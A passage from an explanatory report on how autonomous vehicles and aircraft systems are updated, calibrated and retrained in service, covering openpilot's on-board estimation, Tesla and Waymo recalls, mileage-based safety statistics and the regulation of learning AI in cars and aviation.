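A safety filter's corrections could provide an early warning because they are much more frequent than crashes. Suppose an update doubles SOAR-Flow's correction rate from 0.7% to 1.4%. If corrections were independent, about 2,600 decisions would be enough to distinguish the two rates reliably, or a little over four minutes at ten decisions a second. But corrections come in clusters, so it would take longer. A policy that learned at every decision would also change 2,600 times over that many decisions, and the measured rate would be an average over all those versions. Holding the parameters fixed for a few minutes after each batch of updates would make the comparison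 meaningful but would slow adaptation.

### Small and low-rank updates

Developers often restrict an update to a small part of a policy, hoping to preserve the rest. A low-rank update changes a layer's weight matrix W by a product of two narrow matrices:

W' = W + BA

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, the update has 32,000 numbers instead of a million. For an input x, the layer's output changes by BAx. The rank limits how many independent directions the output can change in, but not how far. Even a rank-one update could move the target point two metres to the left in every scene. Capping the size of BA would bound the change at this layer, though later layers might amplify it.

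When a planner picks the highest-scoring of many trajectories, a tiny change in the scores can move the planned path by several metres. If passing an obstacle on the left scores 0.612 and passing on the right scores 0.610, an update that changes each score by at most 0.002 can reverse the choice. Centaur relies on this sensitivity, because its single learning step is useful only when it changes the chosen trajectory. But if the choice keeps reversing as the vehicle approaches the obstacle, the vehicle may fail to commit to either side.

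In *ContinualDrive*, adapters damaged one planner more than full retraining did, as described earlier. Full retraining did more damage to the other planner, PlanTF, lowering its score from 0.528 to 0.258, while adapters that made up 1.62% of the parameters lowered it to 0.378. A small update may well be easier to store, inspect and remove. But to confine its effect on the vehicle, a designer has to limit the policy's output path or command, for example by keeping the path within a fixed distance of a frozen policy's path.

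### Higher speeds and other road users

At 10 km/h, Wayve's car could brake to a stop at 6 m/s² in little more than half a metre, and it travelled less than three metres if the safety driver took a second to react. The low speed also limited the effect of steering errors during exploration. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase are off by one degree for a second, the car moves about 2.5 centimetres sideways at 10 km/h but 1.3 metres at 72 km/h, enough to leave its lane.

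Suitable learning settings also depend on speed. Wayve discounted future rewards by a tenth at each step, with ten steps a second, so a reward 4.4 seconds ahead counted for 1% of its value. A car travels 12 metres in that time at 10 km/h. At 108 km/h, the car needs 5 seconds to stop, so the policy would give almost no weight to some consequences of braking late.

Learned policies have also been tested at higher speeds. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), a production car with its electronic stability control switched off avoided an obstacle on a slippery road from an initial speed of about 15 m/s (54 km/h), keeping a larger safety margin than the baseline controller. The policy had finished training before the test, so the result supports using a learned policy at that speed but doesn't show that a car can learn one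 while driving that fast.

None of the on-vehicle learning described here took place in ordinary traffic. The Wayve team stopped and discarded an episode when another driver needed the road, and the obstacles in Tianjin did not react to the vehicle. In traffic, an exploratory swerve may cause another driver to brake, and the swerve could then count as a success because no collision followed.

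## Vehicles in service: on-board calibration, software updates and recalls

Vehicles in ordinary traffic seem to learn very little while they drive. In developers' published code, manuals and recall filings, the car estimates a few numbers about its own steering, tyres and cameras, while the perception and planning networks stay fixed until the next software release. Tesla, for example, tells owners in its manuals that a new car has to drive roughly 25 miles to calibrate its cameras before some driver-assistance features work. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, usually identifies the faults in its recall filings by software release or date, which would make little sense if each car had been changing its own driving policy. Companies don't publish everything, though, so some on-board learning may go unreported.

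### What openpilot learns about its own car

Openpilot runs on a device that owners fit to ordinary cars, and two of its programs learn during a drive. The first, *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, estimates the steering ratio, tyre stiffness, steering-angle offset and sideways slope of the road. Leaving out tyre stiffness, which matters more at high speed, the relation it relies on is roughly

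r = v(δ − δ₀)/(sL)

Here r is the rate at which the car turns, v is its speed, δ is the steering-wheel angle, δ₀ is the offset, s is the steering ratio and L is the wheelbase. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, predicts r from the current estimates and compares the prediction with the measured rate. It then corrects each estimate, making larger corrections to the less certain ones. If the car drives straight on a level road while the steering-wheel sensor reads 2 degrees, the offset is 2 degrees.

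A road that tilts sideways can look like a steering offset. On a 2-degree tilt, gravity pulls the car sideways with an acceleration of about 0.34 m/s². At 20 m/s, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15 then needs about 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle to hold its lane. Without an estimate of the tilt, the program would learn a false offset and keep applying it on the next level road.

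A car driving straight provides no information about its steering ratio, a problem for adaptive controllers known as lack of excitation. On a long, straight motorway, the filter's uncertainty about the ratio would grow, and its estimate would then change abruptly at the next bend. Openpilot's programmers prevent this by feeding the current estimate back into the filter as a weak measurement, which keeps the uncertainty from growing.

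The code also marks the estimates as invalid if the steering ratio falls below half or rises above twice the value for that car model, or if the average offset exceeds 10 degrees. Once the estimated slope exceeds 10 degrees, the code rejects it until it falls below 8. The code saves most of its estimates for the next trip but resets the tyre stiffness, because a drive in the rain could leave that value too low for a dry road.

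The second program, which arrived in openpilot version 0.9.0, learns online how strongly the car responds to the steering motor, according to *comma steering control*, notes from openpilot's developer comma.ai. It assumes that sideways acceleration, corrected for gravity, rises in proportion to the steering command, and it fits a line to the measurements with an allowance for friction. It sorts the measurements into bins by steering command and waits until every bin has enough, which is a practical version of Åström's advice to stop learning when the data are poor.

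Openpilot limits the learned slope of the line to within 30% of the car model's preset value. If the slope is 30% too high, the controller applies only 77% of the torque it needs. In a bend that requires 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car initially reaches only 1.54 m/s² and drifts outwards by about 23 centimetres in the first second, unless lane-keeping feedback corrects it sooner. A separate microcontroller enforces fixed limits on the steering command, whatever the program has learned, which at least partly limits the effect of the learned values on the vehicle.

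### The fleet cycle

Developers retrain the larger networks on their own computers. At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company trained a network to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Customers' cars recorded examples, which nobody had to label because the recordings showed whether the other car changed lanes a few seconds later. Tesla then sent the trained network to the fleet in shadow mode, where it made predictions but had no control over the car. Engineers collected the cases it got wrong, retrained it and repeated the process before letting it influence the driving.

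Waymo described a similar cycle in December 2025. A model it calls the Critic searches recorded drives for poor driving, the company trains on better alternatives, and the new version must pass simulation and a safety review before release. Comma.ai trains new driving models, partly in simulation, on drives that owners' devices upload. Volunteers can install development versions before the general release, and owners who dislike a release can reinstall an older one.

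Shadow running is an open-loop test, because the car follows the old version's commands. It tests single decisions well but is weak at testing anything that builds up over several seconds. Simulation can test some of these longer effects, to the extent that the simulated road users behave like real ones.

A staged release limits the number of cars exposed to a fault only if the fault shows up in the first group. A Tesla recall in 2021 and a Waymo recall in 2025 show how much this depends on how often the fault occurs.

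### A Tesla release that caused false braking

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The remedy can be an over-the-air update, so a recall does not always require a garage visit. Some faults in the filings below came from an update, and others had been present for years.

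| Recall | Vehicles | Where the fault came from | Remedy | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false braking, 2021 | 11,728 | An update | New release within two days | Apparently yes |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | An update that exposed a problem with an old rule | New release | Cars kept passing buses |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Old fault | Limits on where and when cars drive | Final remedy unfinished when Waymo filed |
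| Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | 3,871 | Old fault | New release and operating changes | No, closed-lane incidents continued |

Tesla sent firmware 2021.36.5.2 to early users of its Full Self-Driving software on Saturday, 23 October 2021. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla traces the fault to two chips that could stop communicating when a car woke from a parked mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran less consistently, and the software sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles.

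A car 20 metres ahead travelling at the same speed is not an immediate hazard. But if the software wrongly calculates that the gap is closing at 15 m/s, it predicts a collision in 1.3 seconds and brakes. Tesla attributes the false velocities to the communication fault, not to retraining, so an update that changes when networks run can make their outputs dangerous even if their parameters stay the same.

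Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, the company disabled the warnings and automatic braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and began sending out a corrected release on Monday. By 27 October, Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and it knew of no crashes. Nothing in the filing indicates that the fault returned, though Tesla wrote it only two months later.

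The 39 reports amount to one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report over the same period, and a stage of 1,000 cars would have had a 96% chance. Staging works well for a fault this common, as long as someone waits for the reports before expanding the release.

Checking an update against its specification works less well when the update does what its designers intended. Tesla's "rolling stop" feature, for example, let a car pass a stop sign slowly without halting. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the feature, the company introduced it by update in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The software ran for 15 months, and comparing it with its specification would not have caught the problem, because Tesla had chosen the behaviour.

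### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driving software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule began causing problems with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

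This is the clearest case on public roads of a local change with a wider effect. Waymo changed its prediction method, and an existing rule then produced a different, illegal manoeuvre. It is unclear from the filing whether the change involved a retrained network, so the case is better evidence about changes to modules in general than about learning.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, and authorities issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. At the same rate, a first stage of 100 cars running for two weeks would have led to about 0.1 citations on average, so a small staged release would probably have missed the fault, at least if Waymo had relied on citations to detect it.

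Shadow running might have revealed the fault. The old version stayed behind the bus, so a new version running in shadow mode would have started from the same position and issued a command to move off. However, engineers would have needed enough encounters with school buses, and much of the road testing before a release in August probably fell in the summer holidays.

#### After the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and sent corrected software to the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and whether it had put a fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts. A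 school official provided seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of Waymo's cars, and said that two or three more violations followed.

A later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software fix may have worked as intended here, since the original fault was in how the car predicted what the bus would do.

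In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about fifty more passed before the inquiry. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 21 in the second, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to about 0.4. Adjusting for school holidays would make the fall smaller, and adjusting for growth in driving would make it larger. Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents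 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that NHTSA's total is confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers. They can conclude that the problem continued, but not how much the fix reduced it.

### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software from March 2022 onwards, so the fault does not appear to have come from a recent update.

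Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed, and NHTSA replied by asking for an amended report describing that remedy. Such driving limits are quick to apply and work whether or not a network has learned the correct behavior, but they require knowing where flooding is likely, and the original fault remains wherever they don't apply.

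The construction-zone recall began with similar restrictions. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the works, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The affected software again dates back to 2022.

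On 16 June, Waymo began releasing new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. But eight closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

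California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the country. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still working on the remedy, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update therefore did not solve the problem, although it may have prevented some incidents. An update trained or tuned on past closures can easily fail when cones, signs and police cars are arranged differently.

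### What recall filings leave out

Recall filings are a selective sample, because a filing exists only if the manufacturer or regulator decides that a fault is a safety defect. Updates that worked and faults that engineers fixed without a recall are mostly absent. Recall counts are also a poor way to compare manufacturers, because a company that investigates carefully and reports readily will appear worse than one that does neither.

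Recall filings can also come months after new software removes a fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a fault that was no longer present in software released on 7 November 2024, but the company submitted the report on 12 May 2025. Anyone relying on recall records in the six months between would have missed the fault in older versions.

The filings describe the software only briefly. Waymo left the cause field blank in those on school buses, floods and construction zones, though it explained some causes under other headings. Phrases such as "changes to the method for predicting" could describe new training data, a new network or new hand-written code. An outsider usually can't tell which parameters changed or what else the same release contained. Waymo's school-bus remedy also included other changes to behaviour around buses, so even a clear improvement could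 not be credited to any single change.

The greatest gap in these filings is that none reports crash or violation rates from a staged release, while the old and new software versions are both in use. To measure an update's effect, a developer would run both versions during the same weeks, on similar streets, with cars assigned at random, and a staged release comes close to this. Before-and-after counts are a weak substitute because traffic, weather and fleet size also change.

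### Why a safety record needs so many miles

Manufacturers usually respond to doubts about individual incidents by citing the safety record of the whole fleet. The basic calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which takes the American death rate for human drivers as 1.09 per 100 million miles and calculates how far an autonomous fleet must drive without a death to show that its rate is lower.

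If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% at the human rate:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

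All of this assumes a single λ. If version i has a rate λᵢ and drives nᵢ miles, the probability of no deaths depends on the sum of λᵢnᵢ. Driving 275 million miles without a death then shows that the mileage-weighted average rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, but the rate of the version now in use can be much higher.

If ten versions each drive 27.5 million miles without a death, their average passes the test. But if the first nine were perfect, the same record would be compatible with a rate of 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles for the tenth, ten times the human rate. The combined mileage is evidence that the latest version is safe only if that version is no worse than the average of the earlier ones. The school-bus release violated that assumption for one kind of behaviour, though it may have improved others.

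An update leaves most of the software, the brakes and the sensors unchanged, so discarding all the miles driven before it would be too strict. Counting any of those miles as evidence still requires an argument about how the update affects their relevance.

### Waymo's crash record

*Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (American Bazaar, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo claimed more than 170 million autonomous miles and, compared with human drivers, 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. That is a reduction of 92%. Rivers notes that by November the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

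Waymo's 170 million miles are too few to compare its death rate reliably with that of human drivers. At the human rate, a fleet would have about 1.9 deaths on average over that distance and a 16% chance of none. Waymo vehicles have also been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. A raw count of deaths would include that crash, although Waymo's driving did not cause it.

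Serious injuries are more common and give much better evidence. If humans on comparable roads have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, they would have 34 over 170 million miles. A fleet with a thirteenth of that rate would have two or three. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the fleet's rate would still be 77% below the human rate, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

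The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo's staff adjust the human figures for the cities and types of road where its cars operate, and have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. But the company collects the mileage data and selects the benchmark, and it has limited where its cars drive in bad weather. A human average also includes drunk and speeding drivers, so it is a fair benchmark for judging whether robotaxis reduce harm, but less so for judging whether they match a careful driver.

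The record provides less evidence about any single release. Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and receives a new version every eight weeks, so that each version covers 24 million miles. If a version has no serious-injury crashes, the 95% upper limit on its rate of such crashes is 0.125 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.2. With one crash the limit rises to 0.198, and with two it exceeds the human rate. For deaths, a version with none would have an upper limit of 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

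Waymo's recalls are compatible with its claim that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. None of the illegal school bus passes in the 2025 filing led to a collision, so crash records would not have revealed that fault.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the standard calculation leaves out everything engineers learn about a vehicle before it drives, by testing its parts, analysing its hazards and running simulations. Bayesian inference can include this evidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, but people rarely have good grounds for choosing a complete prior. An optimistic prior can determine the result before any driving data are considered.

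Their method requires much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious target ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let p be the rate that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding, with ε below p, and suppose the vehicle drives n miles without a death. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where good systems have the lowest chance of a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where bad systems have the highest chance of one. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then

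c = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Solving for the number of miles gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The table shows the miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million.

| Confidence in the target before driving | Target is 1% of the human rate | Target is half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
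| 10% | 476 million | 943 million |

The method needs about a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated when the earlier evidence is strong, and more when it is weak. If the prior confidence, θ, is 95%, it needs no miles, because the assessor already has the required confidence. A manufacturer therefore can't declare a convenient θ, but must base it on evidence independent of the miles used in the formula.

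The other conditions are that the failure rate stays constant, the miles driven are representative of future use, and failures are independent from mile to mile. An update can change the failure rate, and an expansion onto freeways can make the earlier miles unrepresentative. If deaths have occurred, the assessor also needs a lower limit on the failure rate that the system could plausibly achieve.

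#### Carrying confidence across an update

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to updates. The assessor can state how confident they are that the new system is at least as good as the old one, instead of assuming it.

Doubt can accumulate quickly over successive updates. Suppose there is 95% confidence that the old version's rate is at most p, and 95% confidence that the new version is no worse. The probability that at least one of these claims is false is at most 10%, so confidence that the new version's rate is also at most p is at least 90%. After five such updates with no new mileage, this lower bound falls to 70%. If confidence in each update were 99%, the bound after five updates would be 90%.

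Engineers judging whether the new version is no worse than the old one must also take the old version's record into account. An excellent record suggests that the old version is better, and therefore harder to match, so engineers who were 95% sure of an improvement before seeing the record may have to lower that figure afterwards. Driving the new version can rebuild confidence, but a vehicle that changes its policy every day would never drive far enough between changes. Almost all the confidence in such a vehicle has to come from knowing what each change can do.

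### What to redo after retraining

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, with evidence for each claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out how to build one for a learned component. The process covers the component's role in the vehicle, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the integration into the whole system. Retraining affects the data, the training and the verification. It may also affect integration, and developers can overlook this effect because the component's interface looks the same.

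When a predictor changes, engineers updating the safety argument have to trace every decision that uses its predictions, including those made by rules that nobody has edited. The school-bus fault shows why. The claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing depends on the car recognising the bus and its lights, predicting what the bus will do, applying the right priority rule and, sometimes, getting a correct answer from a remote assistant. A new predictor could forecast buses' movements more accurately on average and still trigger the wrong rule.

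The table gives a reasonable minimum for different kinds of update.

| What changes | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| A calibration value within tested limits | Tests across the whole permitted range | Checks that the value is valid and the limits still apply |
| Object detector | Brake tests, list of hazards | Detection and delay by object and weather, planner thresholds, closed-loop tests |
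| Prediction of other road users | Sensor and detector tests | Forecast tests, every rule that uses a forecast, closed-loop tests |
| End-to-end driving network | Vehicle hardware tests, list of hazards | Almost all evidence about driving behaviour |

If the vehicle has a safety monitor, its coverage also needs to be measured again, because training can change the kinds of hazard the monitor has to catch.

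Simulation makes this repetition practical. Developers can run both versions through the same 100,000 scenarios, and if the cars behave differently in only 400, engineers can review all of those. This provides the direct comparison that road records lack, though it will not reveal a fault that both versions share. It would have helped little with the flood fault unless a scenario already included deep water on a fast road.

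Engineers need many relevant tests to show that a failure is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly drives past fewer than one in 1,000 school buses, they need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Replaying one recorded encounter 3,000 times with slightly different lighting gives far less evidence because the tests are nearly identical.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes keeping such arguments current by connecting the assumptions in a safety case to data from operation, so that a broken assumption triggers a review. For a robotaxi, the trigger could be a rise in how often it moves off beside a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the August fault in much this way, by investigating an increase in events, but by then the new software had been in general use for several weeks.

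## What laws and standards allow a released vehicle to learn

Authorities mostly approve a fixed model, or let the manufacturer certify one, and treat each later version as a new model to assess, which avoids having to judge a vehicle that keeps changing. These rules reflect what an authority will accept with the test methods it has, and an authority may reject a technology only because nobody has agreed how to test it.

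### Aircraft: frozen models only

The basic distinction comes from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a frozen model "learned" AI and a model that learns online "learning" AI.

A learned model, which does not change in service, can go through safety assurance once, before release. The manufacturer may record data in flight and train a better version, but that version needs its own assurance. A learning model keeps changing in service, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees no way to qualify each version, so assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA also warns that such a model could learn something inaccurate or anomalous and become worse than the version that passed assurance. It treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

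Recurrent certification might suit an aircraft that learned between flights. But the neural networks on NASA's F-15 changed their weights 80 times a second, and an inspector could certify only the learning rule and its limits for a system that changes so often.

The FAA's approach also limits how often manufacturers can correct weaknesses in frozen models, because each update needs assurance, which takes time. The FAA wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the change. It also wants to gain experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones before applying it to passenger flights. If on-board learning is approved, it will probably be on those aircraft first.

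The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, applies only to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but excludes reinforcement learning and all online learning. It also limits the use of AI by the assurance level that aviation engineers give each item, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept no AI component that contains items at level A or B, and it will accept only level D where the learning is unsupervised.

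These limits apply to the AI component, so they seem to allow a conventional safety filter outside it to perform the critical function, as in the Simplex design. But a designer can't give a network inside the component a lower level on the grounds that another part of the component checks it.

EASA has started turning this guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist or work with a human, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA told the trade magazine Halldale that online learning in operation "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports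 that, under the proposal, models learn offline and new models are introduced through a controlled and documented change process.

In 2026 EASA also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation among the additions, but not online learning. A developer can train a policy with reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it, so adding this method to the guidance doesn't allow an aircraft to learn by trial and error in flight.

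Two committees, SAE G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe, have been jointly writing the aviation industry's own standard as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still in preparation when EASA issued its 2024 paper, and the committees also planned to limit the first edition to models trained offline.

Even frozen networks are entering certified aircraft slowly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an early American case. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough to approve it. Collins chose this function because the risk is low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the assurance level is D.

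### Cars: who has to agree to a new model

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, extends this system to software updates. An authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer must work out and record whether it affects anything covered by an approval. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update, keeping the records for inspection.

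The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision, which is a weak point when the update contains a learned model. Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a change to prediction disrupted a rule that nobody had edited. Waymo's cars are American and outside this system, but a European manufacturer could make the same mistake in good faith if it saw that the code for its bus rule was unchanged and concluded that the approved behaviour was unchanged too.

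Regulation 156 fits fleet retraining much better than learning on the vehicle. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters, and a car that adjusts its own detector receives no such package. The manufacturer must also keep a register of approved software versions, with data for checking that the copy in a car is intact. A car that had rewritten part of its approved network would fail that check, as a tampered copy would. Stored calibration values avoid this conflict if the manufacturer keeps them separate from the program and gets their whole permitted range approved.

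EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, initially in small series. It adds an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and a duty to report safety-relevant events in service, and it uses the same kind of software identification. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote planned for June. UN vehicle regulations usually enter into force about six months after adoption, so this one is unlikely to have applied to any vehicle on the road by early December.

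In the United States, federal regulators do not approve cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with learned driving policies, and NHTSA intervenes later if it finds a defect. A company could therefore sell a car that learns while driving without first getting federal approval. But recalls would be harder because a release number would no longer identify the faulty cars. If 10,000 cars had each learned their own parameters, the manufacturer would have to examine every car's memory or recall all of them.

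China's system falls between the two. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars that requires manufacturers to file an over-the-air update with the ministry before sending it out. An update that changes the car's approved technical characteristics needs a new permit. The notice also bars manufacturers from using updates to hide defects, so a correction to a dangerous fault has to go through the recall system. Filings give the ministry a list of every version on the road, which American regulators don't automatically have, but they don't show that anyone has tested those versions.

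#### Industry standards

Two voluntary standards matter most for the engineering. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from choosing data to monitoring after release. A developer who retrains the AI has to return to the earlier steps and renew the evidence for them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and a process for keeping it valid when the product changes.

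UL 4600 sets goals and mostly leaves the choice of technique to the developer. In principle, a developer could include learning on the vehicle if the safety case showed that every change the vehicle might make was acceptable. Showing this is manageable for a steering offset, but none of the proofs or experiments described earlier shows it for a driving policy, and neither standard provides a numerical limit that would make it easier.

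### Tesla's driver assistance before the EU committee

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the clearest current test of how Europe approves software that will change. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026, and Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but RDW says the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. There is no sign that its networks learn on the car. Regulators instead have to decide how to approve a network that Tesla will retrain and replace.

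UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance of this kind. *ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), gives two reasons why an end-to-end network may fail to meet it. Engineers sometimes can't hold such a network to specific limits in practice, and traditional tests rely on repeatable behaviour, which the network may not show. Because the ordinary rules did not fit, the Netherlands used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology. The manufacturer has to explain which requirements its system can't meet and provide test results showing that the system is at least as safe as those requirements would ensure.

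RDW audited Tesla's safety management, assessed the safety concept and the simulation tools, and tested the car on a track and on public roads. This took more than a year and a half. If Tesla released a retrained network every eight weeks, about ten new versions would appear in the time it took to approve one, so RDW couldn't repeat the whole process for each.

What happens instead is less clear. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that a European authority tests every update before release and can refuse it. That goes further than Regulation 156, which lets the manufacturer decide whether an update needs to go to the authority. Gouweleeuw and Mostert state only that updates are assessed for their impact on the exemptions. That assessment would be narrow for a conventional controller. But RDW granted the exemptions because the network couldn't be tied to specific limits, and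 retraining may change any part of its behaviour, so an adequate assessment would have to be almost as broad as the approval.

Tesla's software had a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's transport administration wanted it removed, and after talks with Germany, Tesla capped it at 10%, TechCentral.ie reports. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, that lowers the highest selectable speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The negotiation was easy because the cap is one number that anybody can check. A member state that disliked how the network behaves near cyclists would have no comparable number to negotiate.

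An EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee discussed the case in June and October without voting, and ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) puts the next meeting on 15 December. The agenda allows for a vote, but one may not take place. Twelve member states already permit the system. According to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), they hold 28.6% of the population, and adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 states and 62.4%. Germany supports an EU approval. France refused the system in July over speeding, then allowed road tests in September, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*.

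If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, TechCentral.ie reports, citing the Danish road authority. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the Commission would have to start adapting the general rules if the committee agrees, which would affect more than Tesla. The group objects that the committee meets in private, so outsiders cannot question the evidence for what is in effect a policy change.

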